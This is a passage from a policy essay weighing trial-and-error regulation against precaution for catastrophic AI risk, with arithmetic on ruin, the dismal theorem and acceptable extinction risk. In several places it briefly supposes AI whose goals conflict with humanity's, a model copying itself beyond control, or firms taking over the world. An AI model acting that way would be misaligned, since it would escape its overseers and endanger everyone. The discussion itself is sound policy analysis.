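Thierer makes an exception for some harms. The 2022 draft reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Because of the "or", any one of these qualities would seem to be enough, so human extinction would qualify however unlikely it was. But the same reading would also allow extreme controls on ladders, because falls from them directly threaten life and limb, and Thierer is very unlikely to want that.

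The alternative is that a harm must have most or all of these qualities together. A table in Thierer's 2016 book suggests this reading. It separates harms for which precaution might make sense from those for which it generally doesn't, and the second group includes harms that are "highly improbable" or have an unclear timeline. On this reading, the exception would leave out much of what people fear from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, saw a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050. A 5% chance is not highly probable, and most of the period to 2050 is too far off to count as immediate. The table also doesn't cover harms whose probability is unknown.

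Thierer's own examples suggest that he does not hold the strict view. He accepts that governments should restrict uranium and bazookas. Most people who wanted a bazooka would probably never kill anyone with it, but governments ban bazookas because the rare misuse would be so terrible. The 2023 study calls the risks of autonomous weapons "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" and allows that some precaution may be necessary. That passage doesn't address whether the harm is highly probable.

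He also wants regulators to compare costs and benefits in every case, which would allow more precaution than the table does. The simplest version of this analysis multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing a million lives counts as much as the certain loss of 10,000. If nobody knows the probability, regulators cannot do this calculation, so the burden of proof decides the outcome and the laboratory goes ahead. That seems hard to justify when the laboratory holds most of the evidence about its own model and its critics have to make their case without it.

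Thierer could answer that a lower standard would let anyone stop a technology by imagining a disaster. That is a real danger, related to Pascal's mugging, in which a minuscule chance of an enormous loss determines every decision. But 5% is not minuscule, and people insure their houses against much less likely losses. Wildavsky's phrase "most likely or most dangerous" fits this case better than Thierer's table does.

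### The argument in five premises

The claims of Hayek, Kirzner, Wildavsky and Thierer fit together into an argument that is stronger than any of them alone:

1. Knowledge about safety is dispersed among the many people who build and use a technology, and they acquire it mainly through use.
2. Errors give prompt signals that people can read.
3. Losses fall largely on those who made the error, so they have a reason to correct it.
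4. The system survives each error and can apply the lesson.
5. Regulators have no comparable way of discovering and correcting their own errors.

If all five conditions are true, a society that allows experiments and repairs the damage afterwards should become safer than one that restricts experiments in advance. The conditions are roughly true of the agent that promised refunds. Only the firms using it could have known how customers would phrase their complaints. The mistake showed up in the accounts within weeks, the firms paid for it and stayed in business, and no agency would have found a fix sooner.

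Ruin contradicts premise 4 by definition. A catastrophe from which people recover is consistent with the premise, although millions may die before the lesson is learned. More evidence about ordinary products cannot resolve this problem, because people survived every product they have learned from.

Premise 3 fails even for harms much smaller than ruin. It fails for an epidemic that starts in a laboratory, because most of the victims have no connection to the laboratory, and for everyday externalities such as pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable private parties, and contrasts them with the harms.

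Catastrophic risk is less clearly a problem for premise 2. A model might behave well for a year and then fail badly, or its small failures might have quite different causes from a large one. But if AI spreads gradually, people will have more time to notice warning signs and act on them.

Most of premise 1 still holds. However dangerous frontier models become, nurses will still learn things about AI in hospitals that they could not have learned from laboratory research. The exception is knowledge of particular hazards, such as a model's ability to help with pathogens, which nobody would choose to learn about from an outbreak.

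The possibility of catastrophe does not give officials more knowledge, so it does not weaken premise 5. It may even strengthen it, because an agency that guards against very rare disasters has few accidents to learn from. But the premise compares regulators with a market that corrects itself, and the market does not correct itself after the worst harms, because a laboratory cannot learn from a mistake that leaves no one alive to report it. Officials have a similar problem, since they may never find out that a model they blocked was harmless.

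## The case for precaution when one error could end the process

Wildavsky's theory assumes that somebody survives each accident and learns from it. Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* deals with dangers that might leave nobody to learn. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential, which is close to what ruin means here.

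Bostrom points out that people learned to handle epidemics, car crashes, industrial accidents and even wars by going through them many times. Even the worst of these barely changed humanity's long-term fate, so people always had another chance. With an existential risk, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People have to foresee the threat and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened.

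Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to decide using what they know at the time. A laboratory about to train a much stronger model is in a similar position. The model may be harmless, but the engineers can't rely on that without knowing it. Although they couldn't learn from a ruinous mistake after making it, they can learn something about the danger beforehand from theory and small experiments.

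### Precaution against ruin only

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, try to say exactly when precaution should override everything else. They argue that anyone who proposes an action that might cause ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this rule only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and recommend ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits for all other risks.

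On local harm, they sound much like Wildavsky. They credit progress to tinkering in which mistakes stay small, because "local failure serves as information for improvement". A pedestrian who steps in front of a car doesn't cause everyone else to do the same, and may make others more careful.

Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power and genetically modified crops differently. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local, so a country can use ordinary risk analysis for a modest number of reactors. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, so Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict them. By this test, ordinary risk analysis would be enough for an AI agent that promises refunds, because the harm from its errors is limited. A model that can copy itself would call for severe restrictions because, like the crops, it could spread beyond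 anyone's control.

The crops also show how hard the rule is to apply. Farmers have grown them on a huge scale since the 1990s without a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues would reply that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safe, and that only a very long record counts as evidence. That is logically sound, but it makes it almost impossible to show that a suspected technology is safe, so a great deal depends on who decides which technologies to suspect.

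Depp and others follow Hayek in arguing that because nobody can foresee what AI will become, officials should leave room for experiment. Taleb and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this ignorance when ruin is possible. Greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but the good ones can't compensate for a loss that ends everything. Someone who distrusts the experts' models should therefore be more cautious.

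They also claim that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. (The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" derives a similar infinity from fat-tailed probability distributions.) This claim about ruin is the weakest part of the paper, because if releasing a model and holding it back both carry some chance of extinction, however tiny, both have infinite expected harm and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

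### How small risks add up

If each trial carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The case for precaution can therefore be made without assuming that ruin is infinitely bad.

| Risk of ruin per trial | Survival after 10 trials | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

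Suppose ten firms each release ten models a year, and each release carries a 0.1% risk of ruin. Each firm's executives see a risk of about 1% a year, which they might find tolerable. Together the firms release 100 models a year, so humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the year. If nothing changes, it has about a 37% chance of surviving the decade.

Taleb and colleagues point out that a risk that looks acceptable once will look acceptable the next time, and that someone who keeps taking it is certain to be ruined eventually. But this may take a long time. If each trial carries a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, the cumulative chance reaches a half after about 6,900 trials, which is 69 years at a hundred releases a year.

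Having more firms experiment improves safety, as Wildavsky hoped, when each failure harms only the firm that caused it, but it increases the danger when a failure harms everyone. If ten firms each have an independent 10% chance of a disastrous failure this year, and a failure destroys only the firm responsible, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. On average one firm fails, and the other nine can study what went wrong. If any failure destroys everyone, the chance of disaster is about 65%, and an eleventh firm would raise it. Taleb and colleagues therefore favour barriers that stop failures from spreading, so that people can keep experimenting locally.

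### When one optimist is enough

More experimenters also make it more likely that one of them will try something most of the others think unwise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want only the common good. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

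Suppose the action's true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone member goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. Nobody is greedy and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A grazier named Thomas Austin released some, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

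The members can reduce the problem by sharing their information or by voting. If they can't communicate, each can require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a member of a group of two should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If a laboratory needed approval from ten national regulators, the most pessimistic one would decide, and useful models would go unreleased. A licensing system with many vetoes would therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias against it.

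Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession, and Hayek also feared majorities that could stop a few people from experimenting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority. The stakes also differ. People can still respond to a leak that embarrasses a government, but nobody could respond to an act that ended history, or record it.

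### A free-market economist's alarm

Everyone in that model means well and nobody competes for customers. The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, worries about what happens when people do compete. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* starts with a noisy bakery, whose owner can settle with the neighbours by offering them free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but a government can step in. If pollution affects the whole world, governments have to cooperate, which they do badly. If the harm is also years away and experts can't agree that it exists, politicians have little reason to act at all. Miller thinks the risk of extinction from AI combines all these difficulties with trillions of dollars in possible profit.

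In Miller's account, the AI industry could continue on a path to human extinction even if everyone in it saw the danger and would give up a lot of money to reduce it. A laboratory that slows down falls behind, as in an arms race, and an engineer who resigns is replaced. Competition therefore stops a firm from correcting its own errors, whereas Kirzner relied on rivals to correct them.

Miller suggests letting AI companies collude, because less competition should slow innovation. The proposal is surprising because Miller admires Adam Smith, who called such arrangements conspiracies against the public. Miller admits that the companies might become too powerful, or even take over the world. A commenter on the essay objected that each company would gain by breaking the agreement, which seems right unless a government enforced it. The essay addresses only people who already think smarter-than-human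 AI would be a serious danger.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Tokson recommends picking the policy with the least bad worst case, a rule decision theorists call maximin. An official who follows it ignores how likely each worst case is. If the worst result of releasing a model is extinction, and the worst result of holding it back is ten years without a new cancer drug, the official holds it back.

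The law professor Cass Sunstein has argued both sides of this question over more than twenty years. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) attacks strong versions of the precautionary principle, which demand regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objects that such a principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". For example, strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also stops them from getting good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

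His best example is a proposal to limit arsenic in American drinking water. The stricter standard would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year, although on the worst assumptions more than a hundred people a year were dying under the existing standard. But regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, as Wildavsky argued. On one estimate, there is one death for every $7 million spent, so the new standard might have caused about 30 deaths a year. Other estimates were as high as $50 million per death. Someone determined to avoid every possible death would have had no acceptable choice, because people might have died whether the standard was adopted or rejected.

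Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which say only that a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing. He also defends a narrower role for precaution against catastrophe. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but finds it attractive in four situations. In two, the worst case is fairly likely or extremely bad, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis might already favour preventing it, so maximin adds little. The rule matters more in the other two, where nobody can assign probabilities or where the distribution has a fat tail. Even then, he warns, regulators should hesitate if caution would be very expensive or would rule out technological "miracles", the opposite of worst cases.

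By 2024 Sunstein was applying this reasoning to AI. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he accepts strong protective measures against a real catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He also warns that a society that spent all it could to eliminate one worst case might have nothing left for the others. He calls the article's conclusion a "(mildly desperate) request for help", which fairly describes the state of the theory. For AI, his conditions support inexpensive pre-release tests much more strongly than they support a ban, which would give up enormous benefits.

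### What lawyers make of it for AI

Tokson answers critics who say that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI. He divides the risk into steps for which there is some evidence: people build an extremely capable AI, its goals conflict with theirs, and they die out, as many species have after a more capable one arrived. He then multiplies the probabilities of the steps. But reasonable people could defend probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which give 3%, or 80%, 60% and 50%, which give 24%. His answer also weakens his case for a rule that ignores probabilities, because the better anyone can estimate the risk, the less reason there is to use such a rule.

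Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, takes catastrophic risk just as seriously but rejects the precautionary principle. He argues that officials who approve or refuse something are acting as if they had assigned a probability to the danger, even if they don't admit it. He wants US agencies to write that probability down and also justify the decision in words, because calculations with tiny probabilities and huge losses are fragile. Others can then challenge an official's guess, which is an advantage over maximin.

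Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go furthest, arguing in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because precaution is a general legal principle and states have a duty to protect life. They say states can't wait for scientific certainty because humanity may have only one chance to get this right. They quote an ambassador for small island states in the climate talks of 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." But they acknowledge that lawyers disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or merely permits them to. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers only to "cost-effective measures", so even a binding duty might not require much.

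*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that precautionary frameworks don't suit models like ChatGPT and that rules for particular applications would be better. Such rules would do little about a danger that arises before anyone applies the model.

### Replies to the ruin argument

The arithmetic of repeated trials requires a known risk, but nobody knows the risk, and it may be zero. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies likens existential-risk thinking to Pascal's wager and argues that humans lack the power to annihilate themselves and are strong enough to recover from their errors. That may be true of past technologies, but nobody has tested the claim on machines more capable than people.

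To make this reply more careful, suppose there is a 90% chance that no AI model could ever cause ruin and a 10% chance that every release carries a 10% risk. The risk from the first release is still 1%, but the chance of surviving a hundred releases is now about 90% instead of 37%. This is a good answer to the claim that continued development makes disaster inevitable. It is much less reassuring about the near future, because the chance of surviving the first ten releases rises only from 90% to 93%.

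Laboratories can also decline to run the most dangerous trials. In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira hosted about banning superintelligence, Ball suspected that no leading laboratory would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. He is probably right about dangers that everyone can see. But if the evidence is ambiguous, only one laboratory has to misread it for a dangerous model to be released.

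Defenders of trial and error can add that trials aren't independent, because engineers learn from each one. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every release, the total risk is only about 2%, however many releases follow. Learning could therefore keep catastrophe from being inevitable. But each new model is also more capable than the last, which could raise the risk. If the ten firms' risk per release doubled every year from 0.1%, humanity's chance of surviving three years would be about 50%, compared with 74% if the risk stayed the same. A record of safe releases is weak evidence about whether the risk is falling or rising, because even with a constant 1% risk, a hundred releases in a row would pass safely more than a third of the time.

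The hardest objection for supporters of precaution to answer is that restraining AI can also end in ruin. AI might help to prevent an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and the means of restraining it could be dangerous too. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a worldwide surveillance state, set up to stop a disastrous invention, would probably do more harm than good. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's own definition. Taleb and colleagues share some of this worry. They would rather stop a dangerous activity than counteract it with a new intervention, because the intervention may create systemic risks of its own.

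This reply is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.2% risk of ruin each year, that a new AI model would halve that risk, and that training the model carries a one-time 1% risk of ruin. After about ten years, never training the model would be more dangerous than training it. Waiting one year would add 0.1 percentage points of risk, so the delay would be worthwhile if engineers used it to cut the training risk from 1% to below 0.9%.

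## How much weight a small chance of disaster should carry

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on the value of a small reduction in the risk of ruin. Economists faced the same problem with climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that a slight chance of extreme warming can outweigh everything else in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Other economists have since applied more conventional methods to AI, and their answers depend heavily on a few assumptions.

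### The dismal theorem

Weitzman called his main result the dismal theorem. It starts from a standard formula for how much people value consumption. The utility of consuming an amount C is C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk, and the value of one extra dollar is C^(−γ). If γ is 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, someone who loses half their consumption values an extra dollar four times as much as before, and someone who loses 99% values it 10,000 times as much. Economists say this formula has constant relative risk aversion, because it implies that rich and poor people would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it.

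Weitzman asks how much people today would give up to guarantee people in the distant future one more dollar. That depends on the average value of that dollar across all possible futures, including very poor ones. If consumption growth follows a bell curve of known width, the average is finite, because as disasters get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises.

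But people have to estimate the width of the curve from a limited number of observations, which include few disasters or none. Suppose the best estimate puts a collapse five standard deviations below the average, a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is even a 1% chance that the true standard deviation is three times as large, the overall chance of the collapse rises to about 1 in 2,100. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a distribution called Student's t, which looks much the same in the middle but has fat tails.

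Far out in such a tail, each further tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the value of a dollar by 100 (if γ is 2), while the chance of the fall shrinks by a smaller and smaller factor. The average value of the dollar is therefore infinite. This holds for any finite number of observations, so more data doesn't solve the problem.

A simpler version shows where the infinity comes from. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and suppose the chance of C falling below c is proportional to c^k when c is near zero, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Calculating the average of C^(−γ) requires integrating c^(k−1−γ) down to zero, and the integral is infinite whenever γ is at least k. In the table, γ is 2 and there is a 1% chance that consumption falls at all.

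| Consumption falls below | Value of an extra dollar there | Chance if k = 1 | Chance × value | Chance if k = 3 | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.000000001% | 0.00001 |

When k is 3, rarer disasters add less and less to the average, so an economist can ignore the far tail. When k is 1, they add more and more, and the average is infinite. When k is 2, every row adds the same amount, and because the rows never end, the average is still infinite.

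### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus illustrates the dismal theorem with a building code for land near an earthquake fault. Planners can usually ignore extremely rare earthquakes, because including them hardly changes how far from the fault people should build. If the theorem applied, the safe distance would keep growing as planners considered rarer earthquakes, perhaps from 200 metres to 400 and then to 1,000, and they would never reach a final answer.

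In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that Weitzman's theorem needs two strong assumptions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. To show how odd the second assumption is, he imagines an asteroid that might destroy all consumption and that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it were one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny chances of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

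Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail has been, using the worst recorded falls in output and consumption, including data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. These are above the usual γ of 2, so the average would be finite. The evidence is useful for wars and financial crises but weak for ruin. Even Liberia, which suffered one of the worst collapses, could trade with other countries and ask them for aid, whereas humanity as a whole would have no outside help.

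Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. His original paper avoids the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, derived from how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. But the result then depends on where the floor is, which nobody knows.

One of Weitzman's examples shows how much the value placed on civilisation matters. He supposes a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and that civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption to each person. With γ at 2, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. His formulas give 33% if civilisation is worth only 100 times a year's consumption, which is roughly the usual value of a single life, and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times. The floor does deal with Nordhaus's asteroid,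 since people who value civilisation at 1,000 times a year's consumption should give up only about a millionth of their consumption to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it.

The theorem is therefore a warning to economists against leaving out the worst outcomes because they seem too speculative, since that choice alone may determine the result. It doesn't imply that society should spend everything it has on avoiding disaster.

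Nordhaus had complained that people who accepted the theorem would have infinitely many infinite disasters to worry about. Weitzman called this guilt by association. He listed about half a dozen dangers comparable to climate change, including "runaway computer systems", and thought each might deserve its own rough estimate, though in 2009 he found climate change the most worrying. The tail matters less when people already know a lot about a danger. Astronomers can track asteroids and know how often large ones have hit the Earth, whereas nobody has ever seen greenhouse gases rise as fast as they are rising now. An AI model more capable than any before it is more like the climate than an asteroid, because engineers have neither a long record nor a settled theory from which to predict what it might do.

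### Trading growth for a risk of extinction

Climate policy mostly means giving up some income to avoid a disaster. AI poses a harder choice, because the same technology might bring both the disaster and a great deal of income. *The AI Dilemma*, a 2024 article by the economist Charles Jones, asks what one-time risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year.

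The right weight depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which γ measures. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, without limit, so fast growth can make up for a considerable risk of death. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so rich people gain little from becoming richer, while each year of life becomes more valuable to them.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recalls the earlier article's surprising finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. The ceiling on the value of consumption matters much less when the gain is extra years of life. Suppose AI would extend someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80. If they cared only about themselves and valued every year equally, they should accept any immediate risk of death below 50%. If they discounted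 future years at 1% a year, the limit would be about 40%. Someone who also cared about people not yet born should accept a much smaller risk, because extinction would prevent those lives too.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) shows how much the acceptable risk depends on γ. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) The paper compares a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over the main economic decisions and growth is much faster. In the second world, there is some chance that the AI's goals conflict with people's and everyone dies at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that a planner acting for all of humanity would accept when discounting future welfare at 3% a year.

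| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% |

With growth at 30%, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, since most estimates from people's behaviour are above 1. But they admit that those estimates may not be a good guide to how much risk humanity should take with its own survival. They also point out that the decision may fall to a few politicians and heads of AI laboratories, who may be much more willing to take risks than most people.

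The planner's choice also depends heavily on the discount rate. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with a γ of 1.5 would still accept 30% growth as long as extinction was at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare that far in the future counts for about 0.28% as much as welfare today. Anyone who thinks that people born in the 23rd century matter as much as people alive now will reject this result, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that without discounting, no finite future could compensate for extinction.

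Their main calculations leave out the benefit of longer lives. They treat a fall in mortality as equivalent to a fall in other extinction risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which they consider tiny compared with the risk from AI. This seems to miss Jones's point, which was about the ordinary diseases that eventually kill almost everyone. Births replace those deaths in the population, but that doesn't help a 40-year-old with cancer. A planner who cares about the people now alive will therefore accept a greater risk from AI than one who cares only that humanity continues.

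### What safety is worth

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it less dangerous. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, or $10 million in total to prevent one death on average. It doesn't mean that anyone would pay $10 million to avoid certain death.

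At the same rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones says that if the danger would arrive in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income on it each year could be appropriate. His calculation contains no infinities and gives no weight to future generations, so Nordhaus's objections to the dismal theorem don't apply to it. However, it applies the price people pay to avoid small risks to a much larger risk, and few households could pay $100,000 per person.

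Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes there is little reason to think this response was the right size.

Willingness to pay for safety matters only if spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main scenario, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other values, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

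These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million figure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but at $10 million per life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks, which overstates the return on safety spending about tenfold. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the main scenario would be zero unless the risk were above about 2.4%.

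Even after this correction, there is still a case for spending something. Jones's main scenario assumes that spending a full year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is very pessimistic. The first few billion dollars would probably lower the risk by much more per dollar, because researchers would start with the most promising ideas. A $1 billion programme costs each American about $3, so it is worthwhile, counting only the benefits to Americans, if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 3.4 million.

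Growiec and Prettner calculate larger sums. Even with γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would still give up about a quarter. These figures assume that the sacrifice removes the danger completely, which no actual programme is certain to do. Still, the $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, by one estimate, is very small by comparison.

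### When the risk is too small to count

Critics of such calculations often invoke Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Bostrom made well known. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can raise the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds the contents of the wallet. Someone who always maximizes expected value would then hand it over.

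The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied this objection to AI. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel argues that people use existential risk to shut down debate by claiming that any cost is worth bearing for even a remote chance of saving humanity. To prevent bankruptcy from "chasing phantom risks", he would set the cost-benefit calculation aside and ask regulators to show that the problem exists and that their solution will work.

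The objection is strong against arguments that rest on infinite harm, such as Taleb and colleagues' argument about ruin. It is much weaker against Jones's method, which puts a finite price on every risk. If a life is worth $10 million, all American lives together are worth about $3.4 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $3.4 million to the United States. In Jones's model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is only 0.1%, even though the model seems to exaggerate the value of spending.

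The probability at which the objection loses its force depends on what a measure costs. A measure that costs $1 per person pays for itself if it lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10 million, one that costs $100 needs a reduction of 1 in 100,000, and one that costs $10,000 needs 1 in 1,000. Safety policy routinely deals with risks this small. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is a little over 1 in 10,000, and people don't raise this objection to seat belts. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is hundreds of times larger than the reduction needed to justify a $100 measure.

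However, the case for a measure depends on how much it lowers the risk, and that reduction could be minuscule even when the risk is large. If the chance of disaster is 5% but a proposed reporting rule has only one chance in a billion of preventing it, the argument for the rule is again a Pascal's mugging. Broughel is right to demand evidence that a solution will work, but his demand for empirical proof of the problem is less reasonable when the problem is ruin, because only the disaster itself would be conclusive proof.

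Broughel does accept strict oversight for risks that are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible". For example, he thinks legal restrictions would be reasonable if some AI software were likely to give people an easy way of making dangerous pathogens. But a 2% chance of such a disaster would probably not meet his standard, even though removing it would be worth $200,000 per person if each life is valued at $10 million.

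He also lists eight scenarios for advanced AI and concludes that resilience should be the default, because he finds it the better strategy in four of them and prevention clearly better in none. But in those four scenarios the technology is impossible, the risk is harmless, or no policy can prevent the harm. Prevention could not be the better strategy in any of them, so the count is little help in deciding what to do when a serious danger is preventable.

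### Lives lost to delay

Caution can also cause deaths, as Sunstein argued about medicines. Broughel's example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and he believes countless people in poor countries died as a result. Holding back AI that speeds up medical research would cause deaths in the same way.

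No one has a reliable count of these deaths, but a rough calculation can suggest the scale. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent some share of those deaths and that a rule delays all its benefits by one year. The last column shows how much the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to save, on average, as many of the world's 8 billion people as would die because of it.

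| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |

Six million deaths is a terrible loss, comparable to the toll of a major war. A one-year delay that caused them would still be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, but not if it lowered it only to 0.95%. A ten-year delay, like that of golden rice, would need to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points, or three quarters of the original 1%.

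The table probably makes delay look worse than it would be. A rule that holds back the strongest new model leaves researchers free to use existing ones, so it would not postpone every benefit. Many of the people who die each year are old and would gain fewer years from a cure than a typical person would lose if humanity went extinct. The table also leaves out everyone who would be born later. But it assumes that the year of delay makes AI safer, which depends on how much researchers can learn while they wait.

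### Why a case for spending is not yet a case for a rule

Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem does not include policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect what society does, however terrible they would be. The $10 million figure also leaves out policies. It puts a value on a reduction in risk, but people need other evidence to judge whether a licence, a cap or a required test would produce one.

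Suppose Americans are willing to spend $34 billion, or $100 each, on making AI safer. They could fund researchers, outside evaluators or stocks of protective equipment for an epidemic, or accept a licensing rule that cost companies and their customers the same amount in lost products. Any of these would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 1 in 100,000. The licensing rule might easily do so if it stopped a careless laboratory from training a dangerous model. But Broughel warns that pauses and bans could hold back well-intentioned developers while hostile states and criminals carried on. In that case, the rule might increase the risk. Weitzman raises the same difficulty about climate policy, doubting that anyone knows how to compare the fat tail of warming with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

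Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, because AI laboratories create huge externalities. He asks which policies would help and suggests, as one possibility, taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would make every large training run more expensive, but laboratories could still decide which experiments were worth the cost.

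## Learning by using AI compared with learning by waiting

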